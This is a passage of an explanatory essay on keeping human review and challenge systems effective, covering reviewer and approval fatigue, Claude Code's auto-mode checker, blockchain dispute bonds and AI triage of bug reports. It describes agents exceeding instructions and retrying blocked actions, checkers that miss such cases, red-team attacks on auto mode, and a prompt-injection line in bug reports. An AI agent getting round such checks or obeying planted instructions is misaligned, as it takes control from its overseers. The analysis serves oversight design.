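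The payments company would face this problem if it held every challenged change by default. An employee who wanted to delay a rival team's feature could place a hold with one click and a sentence. If the engineer ruled on each hold a day after it was placed, ten consecutive holds would delay the feature by two working weeks. All ten would take the employee a few minutes and the engineer less than two hours of work. The company could let the engineer's first ruling stand unless a later challenge contained new evidence. That would limit the employee to a day's delay without making it harder for someone else to report a real fault.

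## Why reviewers stop looking

Limiting repeated holds protects the senior engineer's time, but the payments company also depends on its three reviewers to notice faults that nobody has challenged. *Reviewer fatigue* means that reviewers become less attentive and catch fewer faults as they do more checks. People lose focus during long sessions, miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

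### Wandering minds and rare targets

Psychologists first studied drifting attention in people watching for brief signals. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that such a signal is lost if the observer looks away, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen. A code change also stays on the screen, so a distracted reviewer can look at it again.

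People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. This is the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in images meant to resemble baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

How often each target appears also seems to matter. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A code reviewer who often catches missing error messages might therefore overlook a bug that charges customers twice.

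In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The rarity of targets made people demand more evidence before reporting one, but had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from everything else.

Demanding more evidence can be sensible. Suppose a reviewer notices a warning sign that is ten times as common in faulty changes as in sound ones. If half of all changes are faulty, a change with this sign has a 91% chance of being faulty, but if only one in 100 is, the chance is 9%. A reviewer who objects when the chance of a fault is above 50% should object in the first case and approve in the second, while one who objects above 1% should object in both.

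Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger effect when people learned after each decision whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Software reviewers get similar feedback, because nearly every change they approve works. The average effect is probably overstated, since effects were larger in smaller studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices.

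Mind wandering may explain much of the low-prevalence effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the effect.

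The two explanations may overlap, since a reviewer who answers "nothing there" without looking can resemble one who demands a lot of evidence. But they have different remedies. If reviewers aren't looking, telling them to be more suspicious won't help much, whereas shorter sessions might.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one, mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

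### Alarms that are usually false

Hospital prescribing software alerts doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and the doctor decides whether this challenge to the prescription is right. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

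Overriding an alert can be the right decision, because the patient may have taken both drugs safely for years. Estimates of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so the 44 studies give little idea of how many dangerous prescriptions get through. Only five of them examined what happened to patients.

Alert fatigue sets in when false alarms teach people to dismiss alerts without reading them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit that leads doctors to miss true ones. If one alert in 20 deserves action and each takes 15 seconds to read, a doctor reads for five minutes to find one useful alert. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode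 more of them than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busier wards may differ in other ways.

Hospitals can reserve the strongest interruptions for the most serious problems. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports one hospital's results for three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts, which made up fewer than 3% of the total, stopped the prescription 96.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for warnings and 1% for reminders. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the gap isn't due only to the strength of the alert. Still, staff received more than 50,000 reminders, of which only 517 stopped a prescription, and had to dismiss the rest.

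### Permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these *permission prompts*, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026). By August they were accepting 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

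*Approval fatigue* is reviewer fatigue in people who have to approve one request after another. A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users have it, because a careful user would approve even more if 99% of the commands were safe. Anthropic's better evidence is that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This suggests that users read plans more carefully than prompts, though it doesn't mean that 39% of the plans were dangerous, since users can also reject a plan for other reasons, such as preferring another approach.

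Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

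Some prompts are hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

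Reviewers may also become less careful over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period.

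The agents may instead have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out. They treat the drop in comments as evidence of habit, but an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so comments would probably have fallen even without habit. Even at the end, these reviewers approved far less readily than Claude Code's users.

### The planted command

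Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to compare users with auto mode, its automated check. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply this breakdown:

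| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones. Adding human approval to auto mode would therefore have helped less than the testers' overall detection rate suggests.

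Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the commands appeared. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing one.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it also advertised that business customers who used auto mode produced about 25% more code changes. The testers worked in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or auto mode blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

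People do much better in some conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third concerned an action worth refusing. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones, so their 13.6% shouldn't be taken as a general limit on human review.

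Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not have flagged both modes equally often.

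### Relying on the checker

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans on August 14. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions generally. In the version Anthropic described in March, reading files and editing them inside the project needed no check. For riskier actions, a quick filter decided whether to block, and a slower model re-examined anything the filter flagged. The checker received the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations couldn't influence its decisions.

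When auto mode blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In March the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would take about 5,000 such actions, on average, to produce twenty false blocks. A return to manual approval therefore probably means something unusual is happening, so the user sees prompts when they are more likely to matter.

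Users now depend on a checker that makes mistakes. The March version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

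Repeated attempts add to the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If five attempts at a harmful action each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 61%. Retries are not independent, and many are safer than the blocked action, but the calculation shows why the limit on consecutive blocks is useful.

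Many users also share the same checker, so an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit that weakness against all of them. Apollo Research, a safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode, and Anthropic's fixes reduced the miss rate on these artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. In a separate test of three Claude models running auto mode, hidden instructions in web pages and other content never hijacked any of them in 720 attempts on each. This result is weak evidence about the checker, because only about 0.09% of the attacks succeeded even with all permission checks off.

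Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In March it said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. The experiment suggests that few people do, but those who do have reason to keep the prompts.

### Does checking use up the time saved?

Reviewing AI output properly might take up most of the time that AI was meant to save. Relins and Birks argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) that this makes human review of general-purpose AI incoherent for many tasks, using policing as their main example.

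They accept that review can work for a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score. The officer doesn't repeat the calculation, but adds information that the tool lacks and decides whether to act. A general-purpose model may instead write the whole analysis. To find a mistake in it, the officer has to either know the right analysis already, which makes the AI unnecessary, or work it out, which means redoing the work that the AI was supposed to save.

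The argument assumes that checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. That is often true for summaries, but not for machine-checked proofs or for code whose important properties a test can establish. If an AI condenses a 200-page case file into two pages and gives a page reference for each statement, an officer can check each one fairly quickly. But to find out whether the summary left out something important, they may have to read all 200 pages.

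Partial checking also has some value. An officer who reads the full file for one summary in ten keeps most of the time savings and learns roughly how often summaries omit something important. Partial checking doesn't protect the people in the other nine cases, so it suits cases where someone can correct errors later. When a single omission could leave a child in danger, the force may have to read every file and accept that AI saves little time.

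Relins and Birks offer an argument without measurements, and experimental results are mixed. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers who researched an AI's answers were no more accurate for doing so, whereas CriticGPT helped reviewers find more bugs. Review is most clearly worthwhile when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. For example, only the user knows whether they wanted the lounge pass, and they can say so in a second without repeating the assistant's work.

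### Fewer, larger decisions

This suggests asking people to approve a few important things, such as a task's purpose or an irreversible step, and leaving routine commands to automated checks. If an AI agent proposes to delete all customer records older than seven years, a manager can judge that proposal much better than the fifty commands that would carry it out.

A user who is asked about fewer actions can catch more of the bad ones. In a hypothetical session of 200 commands, a user catches 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, or 8% overall. If a filter instead chose 20 commands that included 90% of the dangerous ones, and the user still caught 17% of those, the user would catch about 15% overall. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and similarly finds that sending them more actions can make an agent less safe.

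Still, 15% is poor protection, and Yan's study shows that fewer prompts don't necessarily make people more careful. In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. These users blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who had judged all 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, so we can't tell from this study what would happen over a working day.

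A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" 81% of the time. They saw about 11 prompts each but blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions (40%). People approved most of the rest when asked. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan didn't test this, and didn't randomly assign everyone in the group. Still, the result suggests that "ask" mostly postpones a decision, and that people who already know they don't want something should choose "never".

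At the payments company, the reviewers might have 15 hours a day between them, or nine minutes for each of 100 changes. If automated tests handled 80 of the changes, the reviewers would have 45 minutes for each of the other 20. Suppose those 20 included four of the day's five faulty changes. One in five of the changes they reviewed would then be faulty, up from one in twenty, which should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. But no reviewer would look at the fifth faulty change. If the tests missed it too, the arrangement would stop more faults only if the reviewers' detection rate rose by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to over 50%.

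The company also has to know which changes matter. Relins and Birks doubt that organisations can reliably separate high stakes from low ones. A police incident summary may seem like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone needs protection. A change to the wording of a payment screen could lead customers to pay twice. The company could let anyone send a change to the reviewers, and have reviewers read a few of the supposedly minor changes each week.

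*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents can stay within their permissions and still do more than the user intended. Even after a user approves a plan, the agent should therefore have to ask again before it does something irreversible that the plan didn't mention.

The company can plant known faults to test whether its reviewers are still looking, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of faults would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, while one as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would miss all three 64% of the time. Planting faults also makes them less rare, but the company must make sure that none of the planted ones reaches customers. The same paper recommends rotating people between tasks and not letting anyone approve work they benefit from. Claude Code's prompts go to the person waiting for the task to finish,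 who therefore has a reason to click "approve".

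## Keeping challenges cheap without being flooded

The payments company wants people to keep reporting faults, but its engineer can settle only 100 disputes in ten working days. When filing took one click, people filed 330. The company could make filing harder, demand evidence, limit who may file, or have a model sort the reports first, but each of these would also keep out some valid reports.

### Deposits and entry fees

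Suppose a challenger earns a reward R for being right and loses a deposit D for being wrong. Filing takes time worth k either way. If p is the chance of being right, filing pays on average when

p × R − (1 − p) × D − k > 0, or equivalently p > (D + k) / (D + R).

With R = $200, D = $50 and k = $10, the cut-off is 60/250, or 24%. Without the deposit it would be 5%, so the deposit discourages people whose chance of being right is between 5% and 24%.

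The company may want to hear from some of those people. If a check costs $20 of an engineer's time and a faulty release costs $1,000, an engineer who has time should check any change with more than a 2% chance of a fault. A higher cut-off makes sense only when the queue is full and each check displaces another.

Raising the deposit affects people unequally. The table compares someone who weighs gains and losses equally with a cautious person who counts each dollar lost as two.

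| Deposit | Cut-off, ordinary challenger | Cut-off, cautious challenger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 10% |
| $50 | 24% | 39% |
| $200 | 53% | 69% |

If filing a challenge requires $200, a cautious support worker who is 60% sure that a change is faulty stays silent. Someone who doesn't have $200 can't file at all, however sure they are.

An entry fee is harsher than a deposit because people who are right also pay it. Replacing the $50 deposit with a $50 fee would raise the first cut-off to 30%. People keep suggesting that curl charge a fee. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg objects that international payments are awkward, that curl would lose some real findings, and that charge-backs and complaints would create more work for the maintainers. He thinks ending the bounty is better, though he concedes that curl may have to charge one day.

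The formula supports him. A reporter who believed they had a 5% chance of winning curl's smallest bounty, $500, could expect $25, so a $30 fee would deter them. But someone who believed they had the same chance of winning the $10,000 reward could expect $500 and would pay the fee. Ending the bounty removed the incentive in both cases without curl having to process payments. Now that curl pays nothing, a fee would mostly fall on people who report flaws as a favour.

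### Bonds in blockchain disputes

The largest deposits in use are on blockchains, public records maintained by many computers that all repeat the same calculations. This repetition makes computing on a blockchain such as Ethereum expensive, so a network called Arbitrum One processes transactions separately and posts the results to Ethereum about once an hour. A result becomes final after about seven days unless someone disputes it.

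In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly narrow their disagreement until it concerns a single step of the computation, much like the debate about counting primes. Ethereum then runs that step to determine the winner. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), the current version of the protocol, BoLD, went live in February 2025.

Arbitrum requires anyone who posts a result to put up a bond of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency (about $9 million at the October 2024 price). Taking a dispute to its last step requires two more bonds, of 555 and 79 ETH, or about $1.6 million in total. A challenger also needs the 3,600 ETH if nobody has yet posted the correct result. The side that is right gets its bonds back, and the other side loses all of its bonds.

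The computing costs almost nothing by comparison. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* puts the heaviest part of a dispute at around $2.50. The bonds are high because a dispute can delay everyone's withdrawals by another week, and a small bond would let someone cause that delay cheaply. Arbitrum estimated that a week's delay would cost users about $3.27 million, assuming $3.4 billion on the network and a 5% annual return available elsewhere.

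Few people can put up $1.6 million, so Arbitrum separates noticing an error from disputing it. Anyone can run a "watchtower" program, without posting a bond, that checks every result and raises an alert. People who agree that a result is wrong can then pool their money in a contract that doesn't require them to trust each other, but they still have to raise the full amount in about six days. *Fraud Proof Protocols* describes an alternative that needs only a small bond, because the parties produce a compact mathematical proof if someone challenges a result.

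If the winner received the loser's whole bond, a cheat about to be caught could challenge itself from a second account and recover its own money. Arbitrum therefore pays defenders only 1% of what it confiscates and sends the rest to a common treasury. The payments company would have a similar problem if it paid $200 for each fault found, because an engineer could plant faults for a friend to report.

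Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025) analyse these incentives in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*. If ten people each spend $3,000 checking the same result and only one can win, the reward must exceed $30,000 for checking to pay. If the cheat can also control whose challenge counts first, honest challengers never win. Sharing the reward among everyone who proves the fraud avoids the race, but a cheat with four of the ten winning accounts would then recover 40% of the reward. Sharing works only if the cheat can't open unlimited accounts, and the model assumes that the cheat controls fewer than half of them. The protocol can also destroy part of the cheat's bond, which guarantees that the cheat loses money.

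### Checking that a model really ran

Engineers have adapted dispute games to AI because customers who rent a model can't see what the provider runs. A provider could charge for a large model and use a smaller one. In *Verde* (2025), the customer gives the same job to several providers, and a referee settles any disagreement. If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts its result.

Honest results can also differ slightly, because different chips round numbers differently. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, measured the normal differences for each operation in a model on four kinds of chip, and a challenger disputes only differences larger than these. The models they tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. Narrowing a dispute to a single operation takes about 11 rounds if the disputed part is halved each time, or about three if it is split into a dozen parts. A small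 committee can then rerun that operation.

Attempts to change a model's output without exceeding the measured tolerances always failed, and honest runs never triggered a dispute. A final check based on theoretical limits to rounding error took less computation but let through up to 2.4% of attacks on one language model. The method requires a model whose weights are available and a committee with an honest majority.

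These systems can show that a provider ran the agreed model, but not that the model's answer is right. If the model writes a faulty payment change, rerunning it will reproduce the fault. Large deposits also suit disputes about computation better than disputes about judgement. Ethereum can settle the last step of a computational dispute with certainty, so an honest challenger knows the bond will be returned. But when pairs of scientists judged the same criticism of a paper, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, so a challenger who was right could easily lose a deposit to such a panel.

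### Evidence that is easy to supply only if the claim is true

A deposit is the same amount for every challenger, whereas a rule requiring evidence can be easier for honest challengers to meet. With AI, a reproducer (a small program that triggers the flaw) takes little effort to write, but only if the flaw is real.

Good writing used to offer similar reassurance. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) notes that well-written reports often came from careful analysis, but that inexperienced or malicious reporters can now generate equally polished ones. They can also report a flaw as new when the maintainers have already quietly fixed it. Maintainers can catch this by requiring the reproducer to work on the current version.

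Asking whether a reporter used AI is less useful than asking for a reproducer. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) compared maintainers' verdicts on open-source bug reports and found no significant difference in validity between reports that involved AI and the rest. Reports of bugs discovered by AI were confirmed 11 percentage points less often, but 62% of those reports had no clear verdict yet. Rejected reports that involved AI were more likely than other rejected reports to contain incorrect claims or findings that maintainers couldn't reproduce. A reproducer addresses both problems, while a ban on AI would also exclude valid reports.

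Requiring a test with each challenge wrongly deters people who can see the harm but not its cause. A customer charged twice can't write a test for the payments program, so the company should accept a transaction number instead. For an AI-written summary, the challenger could name the page of the source that contradicts it. Flaws that appear only occasionally are harder to handle, because an honest reporter may fail to reproduce them on demand.

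Checking the evidence takes work too, and running a stranger's program is dangerous. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the software company automates these checks on temporary machines that shut down within 30 minutes. Each attempt costs between $0.80 and $4.90, and about half confirm the reported flaw. Many of the others fail because the reporter tested an old version. Similarly, proposed changes to curl's code must pass about 200 automated jobs before a maintainer spends time on them.

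### Reputation and rate limits

Reputation can serve as a deposit that requires no money. HackerOne gives reporters 7 points for a confirmed flaw, none for useful information that needs no action, −5 for a report that doesn't apply and −10 for spam. If a reporter cares only about points and a wrong report loses 5 points, the formula gives a cut-off of 5/12, or 42%. But a new account has no reputation to lose, so D is close to zero for a throwaway account.

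Reporters with good records can also submit bad reports. In December 2023, someone whose account had a decent reputation reported a memory error in curl that didn't exist. Stenberg read the code three times and repeatedly asked questions before closing the report that afternoon. He called the loss of reputation from one such report "a very small nudge".

Reviewers may also trust reputation too much. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%, and the rest had equal reputations. This is weak evidence of bias, because the same flaw can matter more on one website than another, and the two reports in the paper's example concerned different organisations. Still, newcomers have reason to worry that reviewers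 will read their reports less generously.

A rate limit restricts how many reports one person can file, whatever their record. It works only if the company can tell people apart, because someone with twenty accounts can file twenty times as many reports. Checking identities would fix that, but it would frighten off employees who need anonymity. Stenberg has said he would like to set a minimum account age, which would block newly created accounts. But spammers can register accounts months ahead, and someone who signs up to report a serious flaw would have to wait.

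The payments company could limit each person's unresolved challenges instead of their total. A newcomer might have one open at a time and gain a second slot after a confirmed fault. The main limit on an expert who finds many real faults would then be how fast the engineer settles them. Anyone with a working reproducer could exceed the limit, so a newcomer with two urgent findings could report both.

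### Letting a model sort the reports

In AI triage, a model reads each report first and recommends what to do with it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 9,942 public HackerOne reports with known outcomes. The first three rows of the table come from the one-fifth of these reports that they set aside for testing.

| Model | Valid reports wrongly rejected | Invalid reports let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
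| GPT-5 | 9% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 15% | 56% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | 4% | 58% |
| GPT-5 with similar past cases, one type of flaw | 11% | 14% |

In the last row, GPT-5 also saw up to three similar reports, along with the reviewers' reasons for rejecting the invalid ones. This helped greatly, but the test covered only information leaks.

About 86% of the reports in the dataset were valid, a far higher share than most maintainers see. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 15 are valid. With the error rates in the first row, GPT-5 would forward about 14 valid and 62 invalid reports, which saves maintainers only a quarter of the reading. With the rates in the last row, it would forward 13 valid and 12 invalid reports, leaving only 25 to read. Either way, maintainers would miss about two real flaws, rounding up, unless someone rechecked the rejected reports.

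Newer systems are in everyday use. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its triage system matched human decisions on 85% of 764 past reports and costs about $2 per report, whereas an engineer takes 30 to 60 minutes. Elastic doesn't give the share of valid reports that the system wrongly rejected. Overall agreement is a poor substitute, because a system that rejected almost everything could score well if most reports were invalid. During testing, the system was too sceptical about one common type of web flaw. A person still makes every final decision but may be inclined to accept a recommendation to reject.

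Reporters can manipulate a model through the text it reads. The crudest way is *prompt injection*, where the report contains instructions to the model, such as "rate this flaw as critical". Elastic's system can only write an internal comment, so a successful attack can't close a report or pay a bounty.

Alarming language is a subtler problem. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports and found that the models' mistakes about severity were systematic, so they wouldn't cancel out over many reports. Bounty reports often use phrases such as "could lead to remote code execution", which convey urgency whether or not the danger is realistic. Early versions of Elastic's system adopted the reporter's framing in over 30% of analyses. Elastic added a second reviewer model that assesses each report before seeing the first model's analysis.

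### Checking what nobody challenged

Sorting challenges better doesn't help find faults that nobody reports. In the example of 1,000 changes, people who had to write a sentence challenged 88 and missed 10 faulty ones among the other 912. If the engineer used her 12 remaining checks on a random sample of those 912, she would find one missed fault about every fifteen weeks.

Checking a random sample of unchallenged changes would catch few of the faults, but it would show the company roughly how many are getting through. After a year, the company would have checked about 300 of these changes and could estimate their error rate. It could also check a sample of the reports that the model rejected, to estimate how often the model was wrong to reject them. Both samples have to be random, because an engineer who picks suspicious cases will overestimate the error rate.

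Audits can also deter cheating, since an output that no one challenges might still be checked. TAO uses random audits in addition to voluntary challenges. If a provider saves $1 on each job by running a smaller model, and audits and challenges together catch 5% of such jobs, the penalty must exceed $20 to make cheating unprofitable. Customers pay for the audits through their fees, so funding doesn't depend on finding anyone guilty.

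Voluntary checking tends to decline when it succeeds. If cheating is rare, each checker can save money by assuming that the result is fine or that someone else will check it, a problem known as the *verifier's dilemma*. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) suggests random checks as a remedy, and Lee (2025), in *Looking for Attention*, develops a version that tests the checkers. The blockchain occasionally picks a checker, who must quickly supply two numbers obtained by recomputing the latest result or pay a penalty.

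In Lee's model, tests in fewer than 1% of periods, with penalties under $1,000, could keep every checker working. If checking costs $1 a period and a checker has a 0.5% chance of facing a test, skipping the work pays only if the penalty is below $200. A checker might still cheat by getting the two numbers from someone else. For people who review code, the nearest equivalent to such a test is a planted fault, because a fast response alone doesn't show that they read the code.

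### Pricing the load without judging the content

All these remedies except rate limits require someone to decide whether a submission has merit. Naito designed Flow-by-Flow for places such as patent offices, where even a first look takes scarce expert time. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

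The design scores each submission on things a computer can count, such as a patent application's pages, claims and references. It divides each count by the usual number for the field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results. An application with twice the usual number of each scores 8. Ordinary submissions from people within their allowance go straight into the queue. Reviewers work a fixed number of hours, perhaps 100 a week between them, and carry unfinished work over to the next week.

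Naito wants people who make larger or additional submissions to spend extra time rather than pay a fee, because a fee large enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many others. In his example, they wait at an office that checks identity. The base time is two hours, so a submission at eight times the permitted score would require sixteen hours. Someone who values their time at $30 an hour and expects to earn $50 from each speculative filing would give up even at two hours. To deter the same person from filing an application worth $10,000 at twice the permitted score, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours.

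Rich applicants could still hire people to wait, and the wait would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. Naito presents this method to show that a system can place a burden on each submission without anyone judging its content. He doesn't recommend using it as it stands, and he hopes for a less burdensome one.

People can also adapt to the score. When the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A language model can take seconds to rewrite a long document to fit a page limit. In Naito's simulations, the full design delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. That advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to beat the score within about six years. He thinks they might learn within one or two. Limits on submissions per verified person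 hold up better. Even with the full design, half of all demand exceeds capacity by the tenth year of the median run, so the institution has to ration reviews or let the queue grow.

Flow-by-Flow would have done little about curl's false reports in 2025. Many came from different accounts, and a report of an invented flaw needn't be longer than a report of a real one. Naito excludes fields where a machine can verify the answer, and requiring a reproducer is usually the better filter there. His design fits long submissions that are open to debate, such as a 200-page objection to a safety case.

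### Matching friction to the stakes

Arbitrum's bond reflects how much harm a false dispute could do while it is pending. The same 3,600 ETH bond would be too large for Arbitrum Nova, a sister network that held about $46 million when Arbitrum made the comparison, against about $17 billion on Arbitrum One. It would equal roughly a fifth of everything on Nova, and few people would have a reason to risk that much. A small bond would make delays cheap to cause, so Arbitrum kept an approved list of checkers on Nova.

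The payments company can also make a hold harder to place when delay would do more harm. A hold on new menu wording does little harm, so one click should be enough. A hold on a fix for an ongoing theft could cost thousands of dollars an hour, so the company could reasonably require evidence first. The requirements for release should depend on how much harm a fault could do, so the menu wording might need one reviewer, while the theft fix might need a test on past transactions.

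This is a problem for urgent, dangerous changes, where a false hold and a faulty release are both harmful. If the company makes every kind of challenge to these changes difficult, it will hear the fewest doubts about the outputs that most need scrutiny. It can avoid this by following the example of Arbitrum's watchtowers and letting anyone flag such a change freely. A flag would move the change to the front of the engineer's queue without stopping it, and only someone who wanted to stop the release immediately would have to supply evidence.
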